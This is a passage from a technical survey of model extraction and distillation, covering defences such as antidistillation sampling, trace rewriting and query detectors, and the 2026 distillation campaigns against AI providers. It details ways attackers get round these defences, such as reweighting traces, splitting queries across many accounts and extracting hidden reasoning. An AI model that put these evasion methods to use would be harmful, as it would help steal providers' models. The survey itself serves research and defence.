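With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token, so each token is a hard label. A 300-token answer supplies 300 hard labels.

Chat services usually sample instead, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model continues "The weather tomorrow will be" with "sunny" (0.5), "warm" (0.3) or "cold" (0.2). Under greedy decoding, the attacker sees only "sunny". Under sampling, they see "warm" about three times in ten, and they can estimate its probability p by sending the prompt n times. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for "warm" is 0.046 with 100 draws and 0.005 with 10,000.

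The attacker benefits from sampling even without repeating any prompt. The model samples token k with probability pₖ, so the average loss over sampled tokens is −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ, where qₖ is the copy's probability for that token. This is the soft-label loss. An image classifier gives an uncertain picture the same hard label every time, whereas a sampled token is a random draw from the whole distribution, and training on many similar sentences averages out the randomness. Hiding the probabilities therefore gives less protection to a model that samples its text than to an image classifier.

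Text also gives the defender more freedom. The argument that a label-only attacker escapes a defence assumes that every label stays the same, which a classifier's honest customers also want. But a text has no single correct wording. "Three tickets at £4 cost £12" and "Each ticket is £4, so the total is £12" share few tokens in the same positions but serve a customer equally well. A defender can return one instead of the other without making an error, and the attacker never sees the original. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) aim for this kind of change by rewriting a model's reasoning to disrupt copying while keeping the information in it.

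The closest equivalent of a fixed label is the final answer to a question that has one. An attacker can keep the answer and discard the reasoning, much as an image attacker discards the scores, but this may weaken the copy far more. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the answers of a 14-billion-parameter one. The copy solved 67.8% of a set of maths problems when the answers included the reasoning and 31.4% when the defender removed it. Removing the reasoning did not reduce the copy's programming ability. Part of the drop in maths may occur because training on bare answers can teach a model to stop working step by step.

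### Making the text poor training material

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. This working, the reasoning trace, is what most defences of this type alter.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the probabilities from which the victim draws each token. ADS-C, the label-preserving defence for classifiers, is an adaptation of this method. The defender keeps a small proxy model and estimates how much training on each candidate token would help the proxy at some task, such as solving maths problems. If v(k) is that benefit for token k, the victim draws its next token from

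p̃(k) ∝ p(k) · exp(−λ v(k)), with v(k) = −⟨∇L, ∇ log q(k)⟩

where q(k) is the proxy's probability for the token, L is the proxy's loss on the task, and both gradients are with respect to the proxy's weights. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 and values of 1, 0 and −1. With λ = 1, the new probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, so the least likely token now appears about a third of the time.

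Antidistillation sampling has no limit like the one that keeps the top class in place in ADS-C, and strong settings can ruin the text. *The Distillation Game*, a paper on attacks against such defences, shows a trace that starts a word problem sensibly and then repeats one irrelevant word line after line. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that researchers must therefore check whether the traces are fluent and usable, as well as testing the victim's accuracy.

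In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) build the distortion into the victim model by retraining only its last layer, which converts the network's internal activations into token probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy on correct answers while raising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's predictions and those of several proxy models. The provider trains the layer once, and later answers take no extra computation.

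Trace rewriting alters the finished trace without changing the victim model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tests two approaches, which *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) summarises. In one, the defender instructs a language model to make the reasoning less useful for training. In the other, the defender uses a proxy model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Replacing 30 tokens per trace had little effect. The instructions worked better, reducing the copy's accuracy to about 10%, close to guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

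Savani et al. and Ma et al. both measure accuracy with answer forcing. After the model has written its trace, the tester appends "Final Answer" and lets the model generate at most 32 more tokens. This ensures that every trace yields an answer to mark, but a defended model can then score well even if a customer could not follow its reasoning.

Jiang compared nine defence settings and found most of them ineffective. Paraphrasing the answers hardly harmed the copies, and poisoning the training data mainly made them less fluent in conversation. Removing the reasoning was the only defence that substantially reduced the copies' mathematical ability. The attacker made no attempt to get around the defences, but the victim and the copy came from the same model family, which may have made copying easier.

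### Attackers who choose what to train on

An attacker who receives distorted text can't simply fall back on clean labels, but can choose which answers to focus on. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that does this without additional queries.

The attacker sets aside some problems with known answers and measures, during training, how much each of the victim's traces would improve the substitute's performance on those problems. The defender uses the same quantity, v, in antidistillation sampling, but the attacker computes it on their own model. Each trace in a training batch then gets a weight proportional to exp(ηv), where η controls how selective the attacker is. In a batch of two traces with ηv of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. The substitute therefore learns mostly from the traces that the defence damaged least.

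Allouah and colleagues also propose Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation. It raises the victim's token probabilities to the power 1 − γ and those of a small proxy model to the power γ, multiplies them, and rescales the results to sum to 1. In effect, the provider sells a blend of its own model and a much weaker one. With γ = 0.65 and only two possible tokens, a token to which the victim gives 0.80 and the proxy 0.10 ends up at 0.28.

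The table gives accuracy in per cent on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The victim had 7 billion parameters and the substitute 3 billion.

| Defence | Victim | Substitute, equal weights | Substitute, selective weights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |

The selective attacker recovered about three quarters of the accuracy that antidistillation sampling had removed. After that recovery, the defence lowered the victim's accuracy by 5.1 points and the substitute's by 5.2, close to the one-to-one ratio that Ullah and Khojasteh found when they let their classifier defence change some labels. The attacker also recovered nearly three quarters of the loss on MATH, a harder set of problems. The victim lost only 0.6 points there and the substitute 1.8, although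 the substitute's accuracy was low to begin with and varied by about a point between runs.

Allouah and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound on what an adaptive attacker can recover, because their attacker only reweights answers it has already collected. An attacker could also keep training the copy by reinforcement learning after the victim's text has run out. The copy attempts problems by itself and gets a reward for each correct answer, which needs nothing from the victim. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this against antidistillation sampling at three strengths and concluded that such defences break easily. The victim had only 1.5 billion parameters and the copy half a billion.

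Cleaning up the text is less reliable. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) describes a defence that corrupts the style of the traces. An attacker who paraphrased them with DIPPER, a model that rewords whole paragraphs, still got a poor copy. But DIPPER dates from 2023, and a current language model might remove more of the damage.

### Six attacks and ten defences under the same conditions

*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks and ten defences on open-weight victim models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Most comparisons allowed 1,000 queries. The victims used greedy decoding and returned only text, so the attackers received hard labels in the strict sense.

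They tested the three defences that spoil the text against three of the attacks. SeqKD trains the substitute on the victim's answers to a fixed set of prompts. QEDKS also trains on the victim's answers but generates its own prompts, including follow-up questions. SODA starts from the SeqKD substitute and trains it to prefer the victim's answers to its own.

Two models rarely write the same text, so fidelity needs a different definition here. Liu and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two answers. It is rescaled so that unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Each cell gives the copy's average accuracy on six tests, in per cent, followed by its BERTScore.

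| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.6 / −0.02 | 56.8 / −0.04 | 56.6 / −0.04 | 57.3 / −0.02 |
| QEDKS | 63.3 / 0.14 | 59.8 / −0.07 | 63.8 / 0.18 | 62.6 / 0.09 |
| SODA | 57.7 / 0.04 | 58.3 / 0.04 | 57.5 / 0.04 | 57.1 / 0.04 |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS copy's score by 3.5 points and had little effect on the other two. Trace rewriting lowered all three scores by less than a point each. The QEDKS copy scored slightly higher with DOGe than without it. Liu and colleagues give no estimate of the variation between runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

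The defences' success may depend on how each attack uses the answers, but the training settings could also explain it. With 1,000 answers, SeqKD updated the substitute's weights about 31 times, while QEDKS made about 125 updates at ten times the learning rate. SeqKD's substitute may have learned too little from the answers for bad ones to do much harm. In a separate test with a different victim, SeqKD's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000, which suggests that most of the substitute's ability came from its earlier training. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how these defences would perform against a much larger extraction campaign.

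Three other defences in the benchmark are meant to identify a copy rather than degrade it. They plant a statistical pattern in the victim's text, and the owner later checks a suspect model for it. In one of them, Radioactivity, the check gives a p-value, the chance of finding a pattern at least this strong in a model that was not trained on the marked text. Liu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could remove the pattern by rewriting the answers before training.

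| Text used to train the SeqKD copy | p-value | Accuracy | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 0.31 | 58.1% | 0.38 |
| Paraphrased with DIPPER | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.17 |
| Translated into French and back | 0.80 | 48.6% | 0.09 |

Rewriting weakened the signal but reduced the fidelity of the attacker's copy, and translation also reduced its accuracy by almost ten points. The attacker had little reason to accept these losses, since a p-value of 0.31 would not convince anyone that copying had occurred. The check also produced a false positive, with a p-value of about three in a hundred million for a QEDKS copy trained on unmarked answers.

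Another test needs no mark and compares a suspect model's answers with the victim's on 508 questions. The three real copies scored between 0.25 and 0.47, while a model from the same family as the victim, but not extracted from it, scored 0.71.

The benchmark also includes three detectors that look for suspicious prompts. Two of them flagged every batch of QEDKS prompts, but none flagged more than 5% of the SeqKD batches, whose prompts came mostly from ordinary conversations.

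### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying abilities from its Claude models on an industrial scale (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The total is 16,000 times the query budget in Liu and colleagues' main experiments, but averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

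Anthropic says the campaigns targeted reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. It based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases on corroboration from other companies. Anthropic has a stake in the dispute as a competitor, and it used the findings to argue for export controls on advanced chips.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a company gained from them. The Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* predicted that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its next model, and speculated that a small team was responsible. It described Moonshot's and MiniMax's use as much broader.

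In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had named. The US agencies allege that the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy.

Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says that DeepSeek copied from several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. Those American models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, but DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year. This is a reason for caution about the particulars, though it doesn't refute the general allegation.

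On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, active since early July, to extract model reasoning hidden from customers. OpenAI said the operators had not broken its encryption or gained direct access to stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

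### Withholding the reasoning

Both companies now show customers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full trace, which is the closest a text service comes to returning a label without its scores. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* reports that, in Anthropic's measurements, a copy trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. A copy trained on summaries scored 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower but still capable. Allouah and colleagues also found that their substitutes learned something useful from commercial models' summaries.

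In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a 90 to 99% cut in the data that distillers were harvesting. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. It therefore does not measure how many ordinary answers and summaries distillers still collect, and Anthropic can count only the distillers it recognises.

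The new measures restrict who can read a model's reasoning, block requests that try to extract it, and limit or ban accounts that keep trying. On the newest models, only the account that created a piece of reasoning, or an account linked to it, can reuse it, according to an Anthropic help page. 许 puts the number of banned accounts in the tens of thousands and the blocking system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Some honest developers still have to update their software, and Anthropic charges for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has also given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers who were paying for trillions of tokens.

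OpenAI published its own results in November. Its *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that attempts to extract hidden reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), six AI models played the attackers in these tests, and OpenAI bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. The lower success rate may not hold for people who study the new defences and adapt to them.

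The US agencies also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for customers they suspect of distillation, which resembles *Caliber*'s proposal to add noise only for flagged accounts. According to the same advisory, the distillers already run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so they may notice the altered answers and discard them.

Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of useful information. O'Shei objects that they pay for these tokens and need them to supervise AI agents that work alone on long tasks. The reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following its instructions, and a customer who can't see it may not notice the problem until the agent has done damage.

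## Why defences against extraction keep being bypassed

Most of the defences described so far assume something about how the attacker behaves. The table pairs nine of them with attacks that did not fit their assumptions, and gives each attack's year.

| Defence | Assumption about the attacker | What got round it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse Sigmoid | Trains on the returned scores | Training on labels | 2018 |
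| Prediction Poisoning, label-preserving version | Trains on the returned scores | Training on labels | 2019 |
| Noise near a linear classifier's border | Sends most queries near the border | Random queries | 2019 |
| Boundary differential privacy layer | Sends few queries | Flooding it with queries | 2020 |
| Adaptive Misinformation | Has only unrelated pictures | Self-distillation; matching pictures | 2021; 2022 |
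| Returning only labels, to protect the weights | Needs exact outputs | Following the decision boundary | 2024 |
| ModelGuard-W | Uses the scores largely unchanged | Training on labels; score recovery | 2024 |
| Antidistillation sampling | Learns equally from every answer | Favouring the least damaged answers | 2026 |
| ADS-C | Trains on the returned scores | Training on labels | 2026 |

The papers that introduced Reverse Sigmoid, Prediction Poisoning, ModelGuard-W and ADS-C each report how the defence performed against the label-only attack. The weakness was therefore public, but researchers kept building defences that had it.

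### The attacker moves second

A provider has to choose a defence before the attacker chooses a training method. The defence must therefore work whether the attacker trains on the scores, the labels or restored scores, while the attacker needs only one method that succeeds.

The provider also has to serve honest customers through the same interface. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) point out in *Model Privacy* that a provider could stop extraction completely by returning pure noise, but then nobody would pay for the service. Any output the provider keeps accurate for customers, such as the top label, is also accurate for the attacker.

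Researchers often test a defence against attackers who ignore it, so the results don't show whether it can be bypassed. In the comparison by Khaled and colleagues, for example, every attacker trained on the distorted scores. Chen and colleagues, who designed the defence QUEEN, explain that researchers assume attackers will use scores because scores give better copies than labels. That is usually true of an undefended model, but when a defence distorts the scores, labels can give better copies. In research on adversarial examples, it is standard to test a defence against attackers who adapt to it. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* calls for similar guidelines for extraction.

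### Detecting suspicious queries

A provider can block customers whose queries resemble an attack instead of distorting its answers. Using only the predicted labels does not help an attacker avoid detection, because the detector examines the queries.

PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distance between each new picture and the nearest one the same customer sent earlier. For an honest customer, these distances should follow a bell curve. An attacker who makes new pictures by slightly altering old ones produces a different pattern, which a normality test can detect.

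Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022), in *HODA*, use a different signal. While training the victim model, the provider saves several snapshots of it. The provider later runs each query through all the snapshots and notes when the predicted label settles. With five snapshots, three pictures might give these results:

| Picture | Epoch 20 | Epoch 40 | Epoch 60 | Epoch 80 | Epoch 100 | Hardness |
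|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | cat | 0 |
| Cat in poor light | dog | cat | cat | cat | cat | 1 |
| Teapot | truck | bird | truck | truck | ship | 4 |

A model's predicted labels for pictures like its training data tend to stop changing early in training, while its labels for unfamiliar pictures tend to stop changing late. HODA uses this timing to measure a picture's hardness. It keeps a histogram of hardness for each customer and compares it with the average histogram for normal pictures, using one minus their correlation as the distance.

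Suppose normal pictures fall into the five hardness levels in the shares 0.70, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05. A customer whose pictures have shares of 0.64, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.06 is at a distance of 0.002 from normal. An attacker with shares of 0.25, 0.15, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20 is at 0.27. The provider sets the alarm at the largest distance found among 40,000 random batches of normal pictures. For a CIFAR-10 classifier and batches of 100, that distance was 0.044.

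The table gives the percentage of attackers that each detector caught on CIFAR-10. VarDetect, another detector, compares a customer's pictures with normal ones after a neural network has compressed both. The two synthetic attacks alter a small set of suitable pictures, while the Knockoff Nets attackers send real photographs from other collections.

| Detector | Queries observed | Two synthetic attacks | Knockoff Nets, CIFAR-100 pictures | Knockoff Nets, Tiny-ImageNet pictures |
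|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 and 94.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 and 100 | 73.8 | 100 |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 100 and 100 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 100 and 100 | 100 | 100 |

PRADA detected the synthetic attacks but missed Knockoff Nets, which produced much more accurate copies. When the target model returned scores, the copies made by the synthetic attacks reached 41% and 43% accuracy, while the Knockoff Nets copies reached about 79%. HODA detected both kinds of attack and flagged only one or two in 10,000 simulated honest customers. Its main drawback is that every query has to go through five or eleven models instead of one.

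### Ordinary-looking queries and divided accounts

HODA works because the attackers it targets lack images like the victim's training data, and Sadeghzadeh and colleagues limit their claims to such attackers. An attacker who has such images would produce a normal histogram. For example, the attacker in the ADS-C experiments sent the victim's own training images, which should look as ordinary as any customer's. The detectors that Liu and colleagues tested on language models failed in the same way when the attacker's prompts came from ordinary conversations.

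*MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this weakness is growing. Developers now train models on huge, varied public datasets, and attackers can gather similar data, so fewer of their queries look out of place.

The low false-alarm rate also may not hold for real customers. The simulated customers sent test pictures from the same data set as the victim's training pictures, which real customers rarely do. Hardness depends heavily on the training data. For example, most CIFAR-10 pictures that are easy for a CIFAR-10 classifier are hard for a CIFAR-100 one. A customer with an unusual camera or subject could therefore look like an attacker.

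Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested the detector HODA against an attacker who knows about it and hides the attack queries among normal pictures. The attacker had 1,000 normal pictures and repeated them as often as necessary. HODA still caught most of the attacks, but needed to observe more queries to do so. It failed against Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10 when 90% of the queries were normal. The researchers could observe only 4,000 queries and expected detection to improve with more.

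Padding at that rate makes the attack ten times as expensive. At one to two dollars per thousand queries, 50,000 useful queries would cost $500 to $1,000 instead of $50 to $100. A provider could also notice the same 1,000 pictures being repeated, so a careful attacker would need a larger set of normal pictures. The answers to those pictures would also be useful training data.

HODA also assumes that each customer has one account, linked to an email address or phone number. If it examines an account after 100 queries, an attacker with just over 500 accounts can send 50,000 queries without triggering it. An attacker with the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic counted in the campaigns against its language models could send nearly 2.4 million. Chen and colleagues reply that a provider can link accounts by their IP addresses. Anthropic used IP addresses to attribute the campaigns, but only after the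 attackers had made millions of exchanges.

### QUEEN

QUEEN combines detection with distortion. The provider maps each class's training pictures to points on a plane and draws a circle around their centre, with the points' average distance from the centre as its radius. Each new query inside the circle covers a small disc, and queries nearer the centre cover larger discs. Once the discs cover more than a set share of the circle, QUEEN flags the customer as a threat to that class.

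It then tries to reverse the attacker's training. The slope of the loss for each logit is q − y, the substitute's probability minus the label's value. If the provider returns

ỹ = 2q − y

the slope becomes q − ỹ = y − q, which is the original slope with its sign reversed. Suppose the clean vector for the cat photograph is (0.55, 0.30, 0.10, 0.05) and the substitute currently gives (0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10). QUEEN returns (0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15). Training on this lowers the logit for cat by 0.15 instead of raising it by 0.15. The top class has also changed, so QUEEN is a label-changing defence.

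The provider can't see the attacker's q, so it estimates q by averaging the predictions of several small models trained on parts of its own data. If the formula gives negative probabilities, the provider returns the valid probability vector closest in direction to the formula's result. For queries outside the circle, the provider applies a milder distortion that stops just before the label would change.

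Chen and colleagues tested QUEEN against seven ways an attacker can use the model's answers, including label-only training and score recovery. The table gives accuracies in per cent for an attacker with 50,000 real pictures. In cells with two figures, the first is without QUEEN and the second is with it.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Birds | Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 92.7 / 90.0 | 76.1 / 74.2 | 82.4 / 80.7 | 86.8 / 83.2 |
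| Substitute trained on scores | 87.4 / 10.0 | 66.7 / 1.0 | 80.8 / 0.5 | 83.6 / 0.4 |
| Substitute trained on labels | 83.8 / 81.2 | 54.5 / 53.5 | 73.1 / 69.9 | 73.0 / 69.4 |
| Best attack on QUEEN | 84.2 | 58.4 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| Best attack on label-only output | 85.2 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 76.0 |

A substitute trained on the scores did no better than guessing, which an attacker would notice at once. When the attacker trained on the labels instead, the attacker lost 2.6 points on average and the victim lost 2.5 from using QUEEN, so the defence again gave up close to one point for each point it took from the attacker. An attacker who trained on the labels but generated queries from 1,000 starting pictures lost more, 7.3 points on the bird classifier.

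QUEEN still did better than label-only output by one to six points against the best attack tested. But Chen and colleagues did not test an obvious attack on QUEEN, in which the attacker discards the scores and averages the labels of several altered copies of each picture. Averaging labels this way was the best attack on label-only output for three of the four victims. Under QUEEN, the attackers averaged the distorted scores instead, without success.

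### MISLEADER

Cheng and colleagues drop the assumption that attack queries look unusual. They replace the victim with a new model, trained to agree with the original on ordinary pictures while being hard to copy. The provider alternates between two steps:

1. A simulated attacker trains a substitute on the new model's answers to cropped, flipped and recoloured training pictures.
2. The new model trains to match the original victim on normal pictures and to differ from the simulated substitute on the altered ones.

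The provider does this for three network designs and returns the average of their probabilities. A copy is usually worse when its design differs from the victim's, so a mixture of designs should be harder to match.

The tests used two attacks that rely on generated images. The first uses the model's scores and makes 20 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 million on CIFAR-100. The second, by Sanyal and colleagues, uses only the labels and makes 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 and 10 million on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 substitute in per cent. DNF is an earlier defence.

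| Defence | CIFAR-10, scores | CIFAR-10, labels | CIFAR-100, scores | CIFAR-100, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 84.7 | 58.7 | 72.6 |
| Prediction Poisoning | 78.1 | 84.1 | 38.7 | 71.8 |
| Gradient Redirection | 79.3 | 84.3 | 39.1 | 71.9 |
| DNF | 53.9 | 76.5 | 18.0 | 53.0 |
| MISLEADER | 40.7 | 71.0 | 15.3 | 55.8 |

The two older perturbation defences barely affected the label-only attack. MISLEADER lowered the attack's accuracy by 13.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 16.8 on CIFAR-100, while the victim's accuracy rose slightly, to 95.5% and 78.2%. This is the clearest exception so far to the rule that defences harm honest customers about as much as they harm label-only attackers.

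MISLEADER's result is consistent with the argument about label-preserving defences, which applies only when a defence keeps the same label on every query. The new model can agree with the old one on customers' pictures but disagree on the strange images a generator produces. The result may therefore not extend to attackers who have suitable real pictures, because the new model has to be accurate on those. Cheng and colleagues report that MISLEADER also beat other defences against Knockoff Nets, often by more than five points, but they leave attackers who adapt to it for future work.

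### A parallel in privacy research

Researchers studying membership inference ran into the same problem. In this attack, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular record, such as a patient's scan, was in a model's training set. Models tend to be more confident about data they were trained on, so early attacks used the confidence scores. A defence called MemGuard adds carefully chosen noise to the scores to hide this difference.

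Li and Zhang (2021), in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures*, tested MemGuard on a CIFAR-10 classifier. They measured the chance that an attack ranks a random member of the training set above a random non-member, where 0.5 is random guessing. MemGuard cut this from 0.87 to 0.52 for an attack that used the classifier's confidence scores. Their boundary attack, which uses only labels, reached 0.87 with or without MemGuard.

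The boundary attack measures how much it has to alter a picture before the label changes. Training pictures tend to lie further from the decision boundary, so they need larger alterations. A second attack starts with hard-label extraction, training a substitute model on the victim's labels. It then looks in the substitute's scores for signs that a picture was in the victim's training set. This second attack scored 0.75, again with or without MemGuard.

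Strong regularisation, which penalises large weights, and strong differential privacy, which adds noise during training, did reduce the leak. Both change the model and its decision boundary, and both made the classifier much less accurate.

### Is extraction inevitable?

Sanyal and colleagues argue that any reasonably accurate model leaks information that an attacker could use to copy it. Someone who collects enough correct labels from the model can train a good classifier. A theorem by Chandrasekaran and colleagues supports this view for two-class models that flip labels at random, but there is no such proof for large networks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) write in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that current theory is not enough to determine how extractable a model is under different constraints.

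Even if extraction is always possible, it may not be worth the money. In *Model Privacy*, Wang and colleagues define the strength of an attack as

(labelled examples needed × cost of each) / (queries needed × cost of each)

where both routes have to produce an equally good model, and the definition takes the limit as the allowed error shrinks to zero. The strength of a defence is the inverse of this ratio. Suppose an attacker could label 10,000 pictures for $500 or send 50,000 queries for $50. The attack strength is 10. A defence that forced the attacker to send 500,000 queries would bring it down to 1, and stealing would no longer save anything.

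Wang and colleagues apply this reasoning to a detector of toxic comments trained on about 160,000 sentences. At one cent per sentence, labelling that data would cost over $1,000, while an attacker could reach 90% of the detector's performance with $10 of queries, or about $50 using sentences from another source. But this compares the cost of the full model with that of a slightly worse copy. A thousand sentences labelled by people might also train a fairly good detector, in which case stealing would save much less.

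In their theory, correlated errors also average out more slowly than independent ones. For a smooth function of one input, making ten times as many queries cuts the attacker's squared error by about 78% when the noise is independent, but possibly by as little as 37% when it is strongly correlated.

Misleading Shift, the defence proposed for classifiers, makes its changes as correlated as possible by raising the score of the same class in every answer. It chooses the most common class among the customer's queries. Most comments are harmless, so a comment with a 70% probability of being toxic might come back as 46% toxic. In the experiment, the attacker's copy ended up labelling almost everything as harmless.

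This attacker trained directly on the shifted answers. An attacker who suspected a constant shift could subtract it, or could adjust the copy's threshold until it flagged a plausible share of comments. The theory guarantees that extraction is difficult only for the kinds of attacker it covers, but the actual difficulty depends on the easiest attack available.

Most defences of image classifiers have raised the cost of the cheapest known attack very little. Pal and colleagues needed about three times as many queries when the model returned only labels instead of probability vectors, and evading HODA multiplied the number of queries by about ten. Both attacks are still cheap. The extra queries matter more where each answer is expensive or suitable inputs are scarce, as with medical scans.

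### Cases that do not fit the pattern

MISLEADER weakened an existing label-only attack, but its designers did not test it against attackers who adapt to it. A few other defences have at least partly withstood attempts to bypass them. ModelGuard-S limited even strong recovery attacks to roughly what an attacker could achieve from labels alone. Returning only labels still protects the exact weights of large networks, since label-only attacks have recovered weights only from small ones. The text defence in *Antidistillation is Cheap* survived paraphrasing, though only by an old model.

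Fewer researchers may have tried to break some defences than others, and failed attempts rarely appear in print because a report that a defence held up is harder to publish than a successful attack. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* asks conference organisers to encourage negative results, especially from tests of defences. Until they do, the published record will make defences as a group look weaker than they are. Papers that propose a defence have the opposite bias, because their writers choose which attacks to test.

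The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* examined 47 papers on image classifiers. Of these, 45 included attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10 or on small greyscale pictures of digits or clothes. Only eight used CIFAR-100, and none included an attack on a vision transformer, a more recent design.

### Tests for a new defence

The failures so far suggest that a new defence should be tested against five kinds of attacker. For each, the table gives a result that an easier test would have missed.

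| Attacker | Earlier result |
|---|---|
| Trains on labels alone | Against QUEEN on CIFAR-10, a copy reached 10.0% with scores and 81.2% with labels |
| Knows the defence and restores the scores | Against Prediction Poisoning on Caltech-256, recovery raised a copy from 66.2% to 82.8% |
| Repeats queries, or averages the labels of altered copies | Against label-only output on CIFAR-100, averaging raised a copy from 54.5% to 61.4% |
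| Has in-distribution pictures | Adaptive Misinformation raised a CIFAR-10 copy's error only from 9% to 10.4% |
| Has the same budget and resources with and without the defence | Two label-only bird copies, each from 50,000 queries, reached 49.1% and 73.1% |

The two copied bird classifiers come from the *ModelGuard* and QUEEN experiments, whose victim models were almost equally accurate. The copies' accuracy differs by 24 points, which is far larger than the effect of either defence on label-only training. A new defence therefore needs its own baseline, measured with the same victim model, query images, substitute model and query budget as the defence itself.

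*I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* recommends comparing attacks only when the attackers have the same knowledge. By that standard, no group of comparable papers had more than 11 members. Researchers should state what data the attacker has, whether it overlaps with the victim's, which outputs the attacker sees and whether any of the models are pretrained. The query budget should include pictures that the attacker labels only to check the substitute model. Attackers with more knowledge are more useful for testing a defence because they show the worst case.

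The same paper recommends reporting the extracted model's accuracy and fidelity, along with the victim's accuracy. Evaluating a defence requires the victim's accuracy with the defence on and off, so that a provider can compare how much the defence harms the attacker with how much it harms customers.
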